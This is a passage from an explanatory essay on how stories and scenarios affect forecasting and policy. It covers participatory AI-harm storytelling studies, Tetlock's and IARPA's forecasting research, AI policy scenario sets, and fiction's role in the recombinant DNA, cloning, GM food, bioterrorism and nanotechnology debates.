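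None of the 119 stories mentioned the environmental impact of running AI, though several expert lists include it. Participants were instructed to write about the news, so they had little reason to think about electricity. The stories did cover some things missing from those lists, such as the dilemma of a reporter who distrusts an AI tool but feels pressured to use it. Kieslich and colleagues conclude that public stories should add to expert assessments rather than replace them.

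This is good evidence that people with different jobs notice different harms, but weaker evidence that writing stories helped them do so, because no comparison group simply listed harms. Everyone had also been told in the introduction that AI makes factual errors, can be biased and often fails to credit its sources, and all three problems then appeared in the stories.

The same three researchers used the method again in *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), in which 106 Americans wrote about personal chatbots. Participants could describe good or bad effects, and then explained why those effects mattered to them. Policymakers can learn from these explanations why people worry about a harm, which a list of harms would not show. For example, two people may both worry about a chatbot that remembers everything, one because they care about privacy and the other because they care about independence.

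### Rewriting a story under a new law

In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) used stories to estimate how well a law would work. For each of the 50 kinds of harm from the European study, they had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, write three stories set in the United States in 2029. They then gave GPT-4 the text of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which covers the disclosure and labelling of AI-generated content, and told it to rewrite each story as if the law were in force.

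GPT-4 needed the list of harms that people had produced. When the researchers asked for stories about well-being in general, it wrote about mental harm 90% of the time and never about physical harm. Even with the full list, it produced usable stories for only 39 of the 50 harms, and discrimination was among those it missed. A planner who relied on a model like this to think up risks could identify a narrower range than a survey of the public would.

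The researchers then showed the 117 usable pairs of stories to 234 Americans, who rated each version from 1 to 5. On average, the law lowered ratings of the harm's severity by 0.38 points, from 3.66, and ratings of how many people it might affect by 0.23 points. Plausibility ratings hardly changed. The fall in severity was largest for copyright problems, at 0.89 points, and was also clear for lost jobs and politics. Ratings did not improve significantly for security or social cohesion.

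These ratings measure how the stories came across, not how well the law would work. GPT-4 generated the law's effects in each story, and these were sometimes optimistic. In one original story, a fabricated scandal forces a politician out of a race. In the rewritten version, the report carries an "AI-generated" tag, and news consumers all pay attention to the fact-checks. The human writers in the European study were more doubtful about labels. Of the content creators, 29% thought a labelling law would do nothing to prevent the harm in their story, in some cases because people would ignore the labels or liars would leave them off. The method may be more useful for exposing assumptions about a law than for measuring its effects.

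In a follow-up, *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) showed some of the GPT-4 stories to members of the public and asked who should do what to prevent each harm. After merging duplicates, they had 228 proposals covering ten kinds of harm, and another group rated the proposals for agreement and priority. The researchers removed ideas that a government couldn't turn into policy, such as families stepping in when a relative becomes addicted to AI-generated content, so the final list reflects their judgement as well as the public's.

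### When more possibilities lead to worse forecasts

A longer list of possibilities can make forecasts less accurate. Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades collecting predictions from political experts, gave an example in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He had experts work through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy, because consultants were selling these exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence.

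According to Econlib (2006), an economics website, the experts' estimates for the outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should when exactly one outcome must happen. Afterwards, the estimates for Canada added up to 158% on average. Support theory predicts this kind of increase when people split a possibility into vivid cases. An expert might imagine Quebec leaving, then the Atlantic provinces drifting towards Ontario, then Alberta moving closer to the United States. Tetlock wrote that it becomes "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

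Dividing every estimate by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100%. An outcome rated at 40%, for instance, would fall to about 25%. But if the exercise inflated the dramatic outcomes more than the dull ones, the estimates for the dramatic ones would still be too high.

The exercise most affected some of the better forecasters. Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain events with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and hold them tentatively. Foxes generally made more accurate predictions. But Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* explains that foxes took the scenarios seriously and became less accurate, while hedgehogs dismissed scenarios that didn't fit their theory, so their accuracy didn't change. Foxes who specialised in the country concerned did worst, presumably because they knew enough to fill in the details of each story and make it convincing.

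Tetlock's experts also raised their estimates for events that did not happen, but this is weaker evidence of error than the impossible total. Canada stayed together, but Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty in 1995 by only about one percentage point. A 40% estimate of a break-up may have been reasonable, yet it would have scored poorly. The results also cover only two countries, and neither had the upheaval that the scenarios described, which could make the results look worse than usual.

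### Why scenario planning can still reduce overconfidence

Other researchers have found benefits. In 1993, Paul Schoemaker, a specialist in scenario planning, reported experiments in which working with scenarios led people to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities. This is often an improvement, because when people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, the answer usually falls outside it far more than 10% of the time. Schoemaker suggested that a detailed story makes an unusual outcome seem more likely, and that this bias offsets people's overconfidence in the outcome they expect.

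Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that scenario planning weakened framing effects, in which people choose differently depending on how the same facts are described. For example, people may favour a medical programme when told that it will save 200 out of 600 patients, but reject it when told that 400 will die.

These findings are compatible with Tetlock's. Suppose a manager is 90% sure that next year's sales will be between 95 and 105 units, then widens the range to between 80 and 120 after a scenario exercise. Extreme results now seem more likely to the manager, as happened with the Canada experts. But the manager was overconfident to begin with, so the change helps. Someone who already gave unusual outcomes a fair chance has less overconfidence to correct, and may end up giving them too much weight. That would explain why Tetlock's foxes did worse.

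The form of the question also matters. A person who widens a range automatically gives less weight to the values in the middle, while people who estimate the probabilities of five separate outcomes can raise all five without noticing that they add up to more than 100%. Tetlock also compared his experts' estimates with what happened, whereas wider ranges and weaker framing effects show that people are reasoning better, which may not make a particular forecast more accurate.

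### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

The strongest evidence on accuracy comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Forecasters answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would cease to be Italy's leader before 2012. Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues ran experiments within the tournament and reported them in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014). In the first year, they randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes.

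Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities, and use decision trees, which are diagrams of how events could branch. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for common errors.

The researchers scored forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one, and confident mistakes raise it sharply. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it doesn't.

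Scenario training improved accuracy compared with no training, and probability training improved it more. The table gives average scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month, grouped by when people made their forecasts. Lower scores are better.

| How people worked | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
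| Alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| In teams | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In teams | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In teams | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Scenario training helped most in the first week a question was open, when it improved scores by 0.03 to 0.06. The gain had almost vanished by the midpoint, and in the last week teams with scenario training did slightly worse than teams with none. Thinking through possible futures may help most when forecasters have little news to go on. But these differences are small, and Mellers and colleagues did not test this pattern separately.

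The training warned people not to predict too much change, and not to give a set of alternatives probabilities that add up to more than 100%. These warnings could explain why it helped when Tetlock's earlier exercise did harm. Most of the questions also had only two outcomes, and forecasters gave only the chance that the event would occur, which fixed the chance that it wouldn't.

The researchers dropped scenario training after one year, because they kept only the most effective methods for the second. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training in how to avoid common biases improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of four years of tournaments. An organisation with only an hour for forecasting training would probably do better to teach probability than scenarios. Participants in the tournament learned a technique,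 so the results provide little evidence about the effect of reading a finished story such as *AI 2027*.

### Testing AI policies against stories

Policymakers can benefit from scenarios without using them to estimate probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios for this purpose, each with two endings. They vary in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant developer or several competitors control the most advanced systems. Each scenario begins by listing its assumptions, so readers can see what the story depends on.

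In the "Plateau" scenario, good training data runs short and AI ends up useful but limited to narrow jobs. One ending is fairly happy, with cheap and widely available tools. In the other, a company publishes a powerful model for anyone to download, outsiders remove its safeguards, and a wave of cyberattacks follows. In "Take-off", AI systems speed up their own development, which leads either to great abundance or to a loss of human control.

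The set lets readers try out a policy, such as a ban on publishing powerful models, in several futures. In the darker ending of "Plateau", governments pass a ban after the attacks have begun, when nobody can recall the copies already on the internet. In "Big AI", the United States moves towards restricting open models after a series of deepfake crises, and a few companies end up with most of the power. Someone who read only the first story might conclude that governments should ban such models sooner, but after reading both they would also want to know how to keep the market competitive.

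The usefulness of a set of scenarios like this depends on which futures its writers include. AI progress did not stall in 2026 as it does in "Plateau", so that scenario is less useful now. The Centre for Future Generations also left out any future in which AI changes little, arguing that existing systems are already enough to transform society. That may well be right, but the writers made this judgement about likelihood before they began the stories, so the ten disruptive endings are not further evidence for it.

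*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, proposes using stories to test a single plan, whereas scenario planning uses them to explore many futures. The plan's supporters write the most plausible story they can in which it makes the world better, repeatedly asking what would happen next and whether each government or company is acting in its own interests. If they can't write a plausible one, the plan probably has a serious flaw.

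For example, someone may propose retraining office workers whose jobs AI takes over, as governments have done after earlier waves of automation. Anyone who writes this as a story has to decide which jobs the workers move into and how long it takes for AI to do those jobs too. Anyone who writes about a plan to "beat China" in a race to build highly capable AI has to decide what the United States would do with its lead.

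The group says the method changed its plans. While writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, it realised that neither country would have the technology to check that the other was complying. It therefore went back and added a crash programme to develop that technology, and gave the idea a higher priority in its recommendations. This is a gain in breadth, because the group noticed a requirement it had overlooked, but it doesn't make the agreement any more likely.

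AI Futures Project acknowledges several drawbacks. A story can't easily show how sure its writers are of each part, a problem Yudkowsky parodied. Writing everything out can also make people more confident while they remain confused about parts they skipped. The group considers relying too heavily on a single story the biggest risk, and recommends policies that would also work in many other futures. It also accepts that passing the test isn't enough to show a policy is good.

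The result can depend more on the story than on the policy. The group argues that making AI companies legally liable for harm would achieve little in the scenario of *AI 2027*, where a company racing a Chinese rival may lose control of its AI before any court could act. It concedes that liability could work well in a story about criminals misusing AI, because courts could still make the company pay. Two people could therefore apply the method carefully and still disagree about the same law, but they would at least learn that they expect different dangers.

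One reader objected that governments don't always follow their interests, and that a leader's pride or a public insult could change a country's policy. A writer who makes every character act sensibly may miss such events. AI Futures Project partly addresses this with role-playing exercises in which different people play the governments and companies, so that no single writer decides what everyone does. But it doesn't compare these exercises with simpler ways of finding flaws, such as asking a well-informed opponent for objections to the plan.

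## Fiction in the biotechnology debates

People have told frightening stories about biotechnology for more than fifty years, long enough to check what governments did and whether the feared events happened. In four well-known cases, politicians, scientists or journalists cited a story while officials were deciding on a policy, but a citation alone doesn't show that the story had any influence. A story starts a policy if officials would not have taken up the matter without it. It speeds a policy up if they were already at work and the story made them act sooner or spend more. Often it only labels a policy, by giving people a vivid word for a worry they already had. Process tracing can help distinguish these effects, mainly by establishing what officials had done before anyone mentioned the story.

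### *The Andromeda Strain* and recombinant DNA

In Michael Crichton's 1969 novel *The Andromeda Strain*, a satellite brings back a microbe that kills almost everyone in a small town. Scientists study it in a secret underground laboratory, where it mutates and eats through the seals. The historian Luis Campos says in the Science History Institute's *‘The Andromeda Strain’* (2025) that the book sold two million copies. A film followed in 1971.

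By then biologists were learning to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. They usually put the foreign gene into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Critics feared that an altered strain would escape and spread a new disease, perhaps even cancer.

This fear began in 1971, when the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to give E. coli DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The biologist Robert Pollack phoned to object, and Berg put the experiment off. In 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking researchers to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses.

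About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the research could resume. According to Time's *Doomsday*, they kept the ban on the most worrying experiments and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set safety levels for the others. They also called for strains of E. coli so weak that they would die outside a test tube.

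Campos found references to *The Andromeda Strain* throughout the letters and minutes of the period. An editorial in the journal BioScience used the title as its headline in 1974, before Asilomar. Some scientists used the story to think through what might go wrong, but many of them turned against it once newspapers took it up. Berg complained that reporters made the scientists sound opposed to the research, when they wanted it to go ahead safely. At an NIH meeting, one speaker called talk of the novel "molecular politics, not molecular biology".

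The policy would probably have begun without *The Andromeda Strain*. Pollack objected to a particular tumour virus, and the 1974 letter followed from concerns like his. Campos says that even the secretary of health, education and welfare gave the novel as the reason officials were discussing the subject, but the order of events doesn't support that explanation. The novel did give scientists and politicians a shared example.

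The story may have had more influence on how cautious institutions became. Campos cites the term "Andromeda Strain Design Syndrome" for the habit of making biomedical laboratories more complicated than they need to be. In 1976 Stanford's licensing office discussed using licences to discourage research that might release "an Andromeda strain", partly because the university might share the blame. This resembles the concern for reputation that helps drive an availability cascade, though a university would have worried about its liability for a dangerous leak even without the story.

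### Frankenstein in Cambridge

Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for moderately risky recombinant DNA work, but some of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing for 23 June 1976, the day NIH issued its safety rules. Cambridge Day quotes him warning about "something that could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein".

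Vellucci had other reasons to take on Harvard. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that he once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park. He also knew that Frankenstein was a figure of speech. He told the hearing it was "my way of describing" what happens when scientists combine genes in new ways, as quoted in GBH's *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026).

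The city's eventual decision was moderate. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed to pause the riskier work while an eight-member citizens' board studied it. In February 1977 the council overrode Vellucci and let the research resume under rules that Time described as only slightly stricter than NIH's. According to the National Library of Medicine, the additions included safety training for laboratory workers and seats for technicians' representatives on the committees overseeing the research. Neither had much to do with the mayor's image of monsters, which evidently did not decide the question for the citizens who spent months studying it.

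### Was the fear mistaken, or did caution work?

The epidemic that critics feared never came. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) explains that NIH relaxed its rules as laboratories gained experience and the dangers did not appear.

The safe record of the first few years is hard to interpret, because strict containment would have prevented accidents even if the microbes had been dangerous. The later record is more informative. After NIH relaxed the rules, thousands of laboratories did similar work with ordinary precautions, and companies grew engineered bacteria in large tanks to make insulin. If strict containment had been preventing an epidemic, relaxing it should have made one more likely.

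The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued in 1977 that bacteria carrying foreign genes would usually compete poorly with natural ones. NIH scientists also tested the fear directly by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into E. coli. They reported in 1979 that the viral DNA was far less infectious to mice in this form than the virus itself. Together with the later record, these results are strong evidence that the fear was mistaken for most of the experiments under debate.

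The caution may still have been justified, because scientists had little of this evidence in 1975 and the delay gave them time to collect some. The good record is also weak evidence about the safety of experiments that remained restricted, such as deliberate attempts to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. Laboratory escapes do happen. In 1978 smallpox from a university laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked in the same building. Crichton's readers had good reason to worry about broken laboratory seals, but less reason to expect that a new combination of genes would usually produce a deadly organism.

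### A false report of a human clone

David Rorvik, an experienced science writer, presented his 1978 book *In His Image: The Cloning of a Man* as fact. According to NZPA-Reuter's *‘Duplicate child’ claim stirs uproar*, the book described a millionaire who had paid for an exact duplicate of himself, by then a healthy 14-month-old boy. Rorvik said he had recruited the doctors. His publisher, J.B. Lippincott (1978), admitted in a press release that it could not authenticate the story because Rorvik had promised to keep everyone's identity secret.

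Rorvik called himself a "watchdog". In the same release, he described human cloning as fairly harmless and said he hoped the drama would alert people to the "far blacker" perils of recombinant DNA. His book thus used a false report about cloning to warn about recombinant DNA. Sterling excludes this kind of hoax from design fiction.

Scientists doubted Rorvik's book from the start. Herbert Boyer, a pioneer of recombinant DNA, called it "a complete hoax" in Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (1978). The Oxford biologist Derek Bromhall, whose rabbit experiments Rorvik had cited as support, sued. The court ruled that the book was a "fraud and a hoax", according to the Museum of Hoaxes, and Lippincott agreed to pay Bromhall damages in 1982.

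By then Congress had already responded. In May 1978 Representative Paul Rogers held a cloning hearing, which the historian Nathan Crowe describes in *Forgotten Clones* (2021). Rogers said that the public was worried about human cloning, and that scientists were worried the public would think every cell biologist wanted to clone a person. Five scientists testified about their actual work, including Robert Briggs, who had helped develop the technique in frogs around 1950 as part of cancer research.

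The book probably caused this hearing, given the timing and Rogers's stated reasons. But Congress was already interested in the wider subject. The U.S. House of Representatives' 1972 study *Genetic Engineering* had treated it as a policy issue, and the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment (1977), which Rogers chaired, was considering bills on recombinant DNA a year before Rorvik's book. None of those bills became law, and the 1978 hearing did not lead to a law on cloning either. The hearing was partly meant to correct the impression the hoax had made.

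A real clone had a much larger effect on policy than fiction did. On 24 February 1997, the day American news media reported the cloning of Dolly the sheep, President Bill Clinton asked his bioethics commission to study human cloning, a commissioner later told the House Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime (2001). The following week, Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning. When the House Technology Subcommittee met to discuss the news, its chair mentioned *Brave New World* and *Jurassic Park*. Both stories had been famous for years without leading to such a ban, so in this case fiction only provided examples to cite.

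### "Frankenfood" and European opposition

In May 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that most genetically modified (GM) crops would not need special case-by-case review. Paul Lewis, an English professor at Boston College, objected in a letter to the New York Times (reproduced by Word Spy, a dictionary of new words). He wrote that if companies wanted to sell people "Frankenfood", perhaps it was time to "gather the villagers, light some torches and head to the castle".

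The image had been used before. Word Histories' *‘Frankenstein food’* (2022) traces a complaint about "Frankenstein food technologists", aimed at processed food, to 1969. But Lewis's word caught on, and by October 1992 it had appeared in several newspapers, according to a Boston Globe article listed in Barrett's *Frankenfood* (1999).

It did not change American policy. By about 2000, LA Weekly reported, more than half of the US soybean crop was genetically modified, and an estimated 60% of supermarket products had GM ingredients. Opposition was much stronger in Europe, where governments approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004. But Europe's rules were already stricter. A 1990 directive, issued two years before Lewis wrote his letter, required case-by-case approval before anyone released a GM organism.

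British newspapers used the imagery most aggressively. In February 1999 the Daily Mirror showed the prime minister, Tony Blair, as Frankenstein's monster, under the headline "The Prime Monster". Yet when Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that June that they would block new approvals, Britain did not join them. The headlines may still have had other effects, such as encouraging British supermarkets to remove GM ingredients from their own products.

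European surveys offer some support for the idea that frightening images contributed to opposition. In a 1999 paper in *Science*, George Gaskell and colleagues compared how Europeans and Americans judged statements such as "ordinary tomatoes do not contain genes, while genetically modified ones do". Only about a third of Europeans correctly rejected that statement. Europeans did better than Americans on textbook biology but were more likely to accept statements that made GM food sound menacing. They also trusted its regulators less.

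The surveys can't show whether distrust of regulators or fear of GM food came first. Distrust may make people readier to believe that the food is contaminated, but a frightening picture of the food may also make them lose trust in officials who call it safe. Europeans generally supported genetic tests and medicines made with engineered organisms, which also counts against the Frankenstein explanation. Mary Shelley's scientist built a living being in a laboratory, which is closer to medicine than to farming. If her story had been the main cause of opposition, it should have turned people against medical biotechnology at least as much as against GM food. A simpler explanation is that many people saw a clear benefit in a new medicine and none in a modified soybean.

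Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is another common explanation for European opposition to GM food. British ministers had assured the public for years that beef was safe, but in March 1996 they announced that eating it had probably given people a fatal brain disease. Shipments of American GM soybeans reached Europe that autumn. However, Austria, one of the countries most opposed to GM food in the 1990s, did not find a case of BSE until 2001.

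Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues explored the connection in 55 focus groups in five European countries and reported the results in 2001. Participants often mentioned BSE, but as a typical example of how governments and companies behave rather than as an exceptional scandal that had destroyed their trust. Focus groups can't measure how common a view is, but these suggest that the term "Frankenfood" spread among people who already had reasons to doubt official assurances and gave them a short way to express those doubts.

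### Do science fiction viewers fear biotechnology?

Surveys have found more support for biotechnology among people who watch more science fiction, whereas more opposition might be expected if stories about monsters turned people against it. Matthew Nisbet and Robert Goidel reported in 2007 that Americans who watched more science fiction were more supportive of therapeutic cloning, which uses cloned embryos to produce cells for treating disease. In 2023, Eichmeier and colleagues found a similar link with support for gene editing.

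Like the surveys about AI, these surveys show only correlations, and people who like new technology probably watch more science fiction to begin with. Frightening stories can also make a technology familiar or exciting, as the dinosaurs of *Jurassic Park* may have done for the idea of reviving extinct species. The surveys provide little evidence about Frankenstein in particular, because even people who never watch science fiction know what his name implies. But the results are evidence against the broad claim that watching a lot of science fiction makes people hostile to biotechnology.

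### President Clinton reads *The Cobra Event*

Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, published in November 1997, is the strongest case of fiction influencing a government decision. In the novel, a deranged scientist attacks New York with an engineered virus that combines features of smallpox, the common cold and an insect virus. Victims chew off their own lips and fingers before they die.

Clinton heard about the book that December when he asked the geneticist Craig Venter whether terrorists could combine smallpox with another virus. *Terrorists and biological weapons* (Wright, 2006) reports that Clinton read the novel, was frightened by it, and asked officials and members of Congress for their opinions. John Hamre, a senior Pentagon official, told him the plot was "theoretically plausible". On 10 April 1998, with Cabinet members looking on, Clinton asked seven experts whether such fears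 were realistic, and they said yes.

The experts then proposed spending almost $2 billion over five years to protect civilians, including $420 million for a stockpile of vaccines and antibiotics. In June Clinton asked Congress to add about $300 million to the next year's budget for defence against biological and chemical terrorism. In January 1999 he said that Congress had given him a 39% increase for preparedness against these weapons, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents (1999).

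Some writers give the novel much of the credit or blame for the policy. MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) said the novel had apparently inspired the policy "at least in part". In 2020 Time quoted the terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, who wrote that Clinton held the April meeting "as a result of having read" the novel.

But the policy was well under way before the book came out. After the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, the Senate held hearings, and in 1996 Congress authorised $42.6 million to prepare for attacks with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In October 1997, a month before publication, a Pentagon advisory panel recommended adding $1 billion to its chemical and biological defence programme. Steven Simon, who worked on counterterrorism at the White House, told Wright he thought the president "had already made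 up his mind" by the April meeting.

Clinton's account supports this. In *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1999), he listed real attacks and the remains of the Soviet weapons programme before mentioning futuristic novels, whose authors he said are "sometimes" right. His account is not decisive, because a president has a motive to present a policy as the result of long thought rather than of reading a novel. But the earlier hearings and budgets confirm the main part of it.

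The debates involved a fictional scenario as well as the novel. In March 1998 Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism official, presented about forty senior officials with an imaginary outbreak in California and the Southwest. The virus looked like smallpox but killed people through an incurable bleeding fever. According to Wright, the officials quickly found that they had little idea how to respond, and nobody discussed whether anyone could make such a virus. Clarke designed the exercise to make the people who ran the departments want to act.

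The Nobel Prize-winning biologist Joshua Lederberg seems to have influenced even the size of the request more than Preston did. Frank Young, a former head of emergency preparedness at the health department, first suggested about $100 million a year. Lederberg, who had campaigned on the danger for years, insisted on at least five times as much, and the other experts agreed.

The novel's most plausible effect was to speed up policy by increasing the president's personal interest, which would have helped people like Lederberg and Clarke get more money sooner. It is impossible to say how much the book sped policy up, because it appeared during a rush of television reports, journal articles and official studies with the same message.

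Those sources were less independent than they looked. Young and Richard Danzig, a defence official already campaigning for more attention to biological weapons, had both advised Preston on the novel. Young, Lederberg and Venter then helped choose the experts who assured Clinton the danger was real. As in an availability cascade, the president heard the same concern from a novelist, a geneticist and a panel, but much of it came from one small group.

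### Did the novel distort priorities?

Leading virologists thought Preston's virus was impossible. C. J. Peters of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told MIT Technology Review there was "no way in hell it would work". Norton Zinder, who had helped organise Asilomar and complained about sensational reports of it, said people were "making a living out of scaring people". The magazine contrasted Clinton's $300 million request with the 3 million people who died of tuberculosis in 1997.

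That comparison is weaker than it looks because deaths in an ordinary year don't measure the danger of a rare catastrophe, and money withheld from biodefence would not necessarily have gone to tuberculosis. A better test is what the attention to bioterrorism displaced within counterterrorism. Paul Pillar, then deputy director of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, told Wright that emergency exercises always imagined a chemical or biological attack and "never a conventional kind of thing". He thought this had misdirected resources, but he was criticising the whole policy, not the novel in particular.

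Both sides could cite events in 2001. The September 11 hijackers killed almost 3,000 people without any exotic weapon, as sceptics like Pillar might have expected. Within weeks, someone posted letters containing anthrax, which killed five people. This was a real biological attack, but nothing like the engineered plague in *The Cobra Event*. The stockpile that Clinton's advisers had recommended supplied antibiotics to people exposed to the anthrax, so the policy proved useful even though an implausible story had helped promote it.

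None of the four cases shows fiction starting a policy, even though they are famous partly for the stories involved. *The Andromeda Strain* and Frankenstein mostly supplied words, Rorvik's book led to a hearing that changed no law, and Preston's novel probably sped up spending that officials already wanted. The two books that prompted politicians to act were both presented as having some basis in fact. Rorvik said his story was true, and Clinton told his interviewers that Preston's sources had seemed "fairly credible". Labelling a story as fact or fiction made little difference to Green and Brock's readers, but it may matter more to politicians, who have to justify a hearing or a budget to other people and would find a novel poor justification.

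## Nanotechnology fears and the rise of anticipatory governance

While European governments were blocking new GM crops, Britain and the United States were increasing their spending on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices a few billionths of a metre across. Scientists and officials were determined to avoid another dispute like the one over GM food, but they also had to deal with a story about tiny machines eating the world.

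### How grey goo reached the newspapers

The engineer Eric Drexler told the story in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If a machine takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, and every copy does the same, the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds. There are 36 such periods in ten hours, so one machine would become

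2³⁶ ≈ 68.7 billion

The machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, though Drexler pointed out that they would run out of chemicals long before then. He was more worried about machines that could feed on living things. In a passage reproduced by the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, he wrote that such machines could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario became known as grey goo.

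Drexler gave the grey goo scenario only two paragraphs and a note. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained that he had feared people would be so taken with the benefits of nanotechnology, such as curing cancer, that they would ignore the risks. He therefore sketched a worst case, for much the same reason that people write warning scenarios about AI today.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a wider audience. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He wanted scientists to give up research on self-copying technologies. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and oversight were a better answer. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated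 that fast-spreading grey goo would give off enough heat for people to detect it, and that grey goo slow enough to escape notice would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere.

Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in November 2002. In it, a cloud of tiny self-copying robots escapes from a laboratory in the Nevada desert and hunts people. The next summer, Physics World's *Nano threats and challenges* (2003) reported that the book seemed to have started the latest round of anxiety about nanotechnology.

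In Britain the story became front-page news because of Prince Charles, now King Charles III. Time's *Little Worries* reported in 2003 that he was worried that nanotechnology could reduce the planet to grey goo, and that he would hold a meeting on the subject at his country house. The science journalist Roger Highfield observed in the Spectator that Joy and the Canadian campaign group ETC Group had already issued such warnings, but that the popular media took an interest only when the prince did.

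The Prince of Wales later said he had been misrepresented. In July 2004 he wrote, in *An article by HRH The Prince of Wales on nanotechnology*, that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet. He was concerned about whether safety research would keep up with commercial development, who would own the technology, and whether it would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. These concerns came partly from *The Big Down*, a report by ETC Group. According to ETC Group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince*, he had ordered several copies of the report, and only four of its 80 pages dealt with the kind of manufacturing that could lead to grey goo.

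The fear therefore spread partly through reports that an important person held it, as in an availability cascade, although he said he did not. The press had also picked out the four most dramatic pages of a long report about more ordinary problems.

### The risk that the experts put first

In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. The Better Regulation Task Force, an official advisory body, had already urged ministers in January to encourage public debate about the technology's risks, so the headlines about the prince were not the only reason for the study, though they may have hastened it.

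The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published their report on nanotechnology in July 2004 and discussed grey goo in an annex. They had found no evidence in the scientific literature that anyone could build self-replicating nanoscale machines, and no interest in doing so among mainstream scientists or companies. They concluded that the danger was too remote to concern regulators.

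They were much more worried about manufactured nanoparticles, particularly loose ones that people might breathe in. A substance that is harmless in larger pieces may be toxic as a fine powder, partly because chemical reactions take place at its surface. For a sphere of diameter d, the ratio of surface area to volume is

πd² ÷ (πd³/6) = 6/d

so a gram of particles 50 nanometres wide has 100 times the surface area of a gram of the same material in particles 5,000 nanometres wide. Carbon nanotubes, which are long and very thin, also resembled asbestos fibres. The academies recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals even when the ordinary form of the substance was already approved, and that laboratories and factories handle them as hazardous. They also wanted companies to avoid releasing them into the environment until more was known.

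Later evidence supports this ranking. Nobody has built a machine like the ones in *Prey*. In 2008, however, Craig Poland and colleagues injected carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and found that long ones caused inflammation and scarring like that caused by asbestos. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans.

Drexler had changed his mind too. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would work better without self-copying machines, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that grey goo required. Drexler called the scenario an "obsolete distraction". He wished he had given it a less catchy name and had described a desktop factory earlier, since a bulky box with a fan and rubber feet is hard to imagine as a swarm. He thought the main danger was how people would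 choose to use the technology, including in war.

He was probably right that newspapers covered grey goo at the expense of other dangers. Its effect on officials is less clear. Publicity about this far-fetched story may have helped prompt the government to request the British study, whose advice was mostly about nanoparticles. The government was slow to act on that advice. In 2007 its Council for Science and Technology found that Britain had spent only about £600,000 a year on the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials over the previous five years. Grey goo does not explain this neglect well, because the academies had dismissed it in 2004.

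### What the public thought

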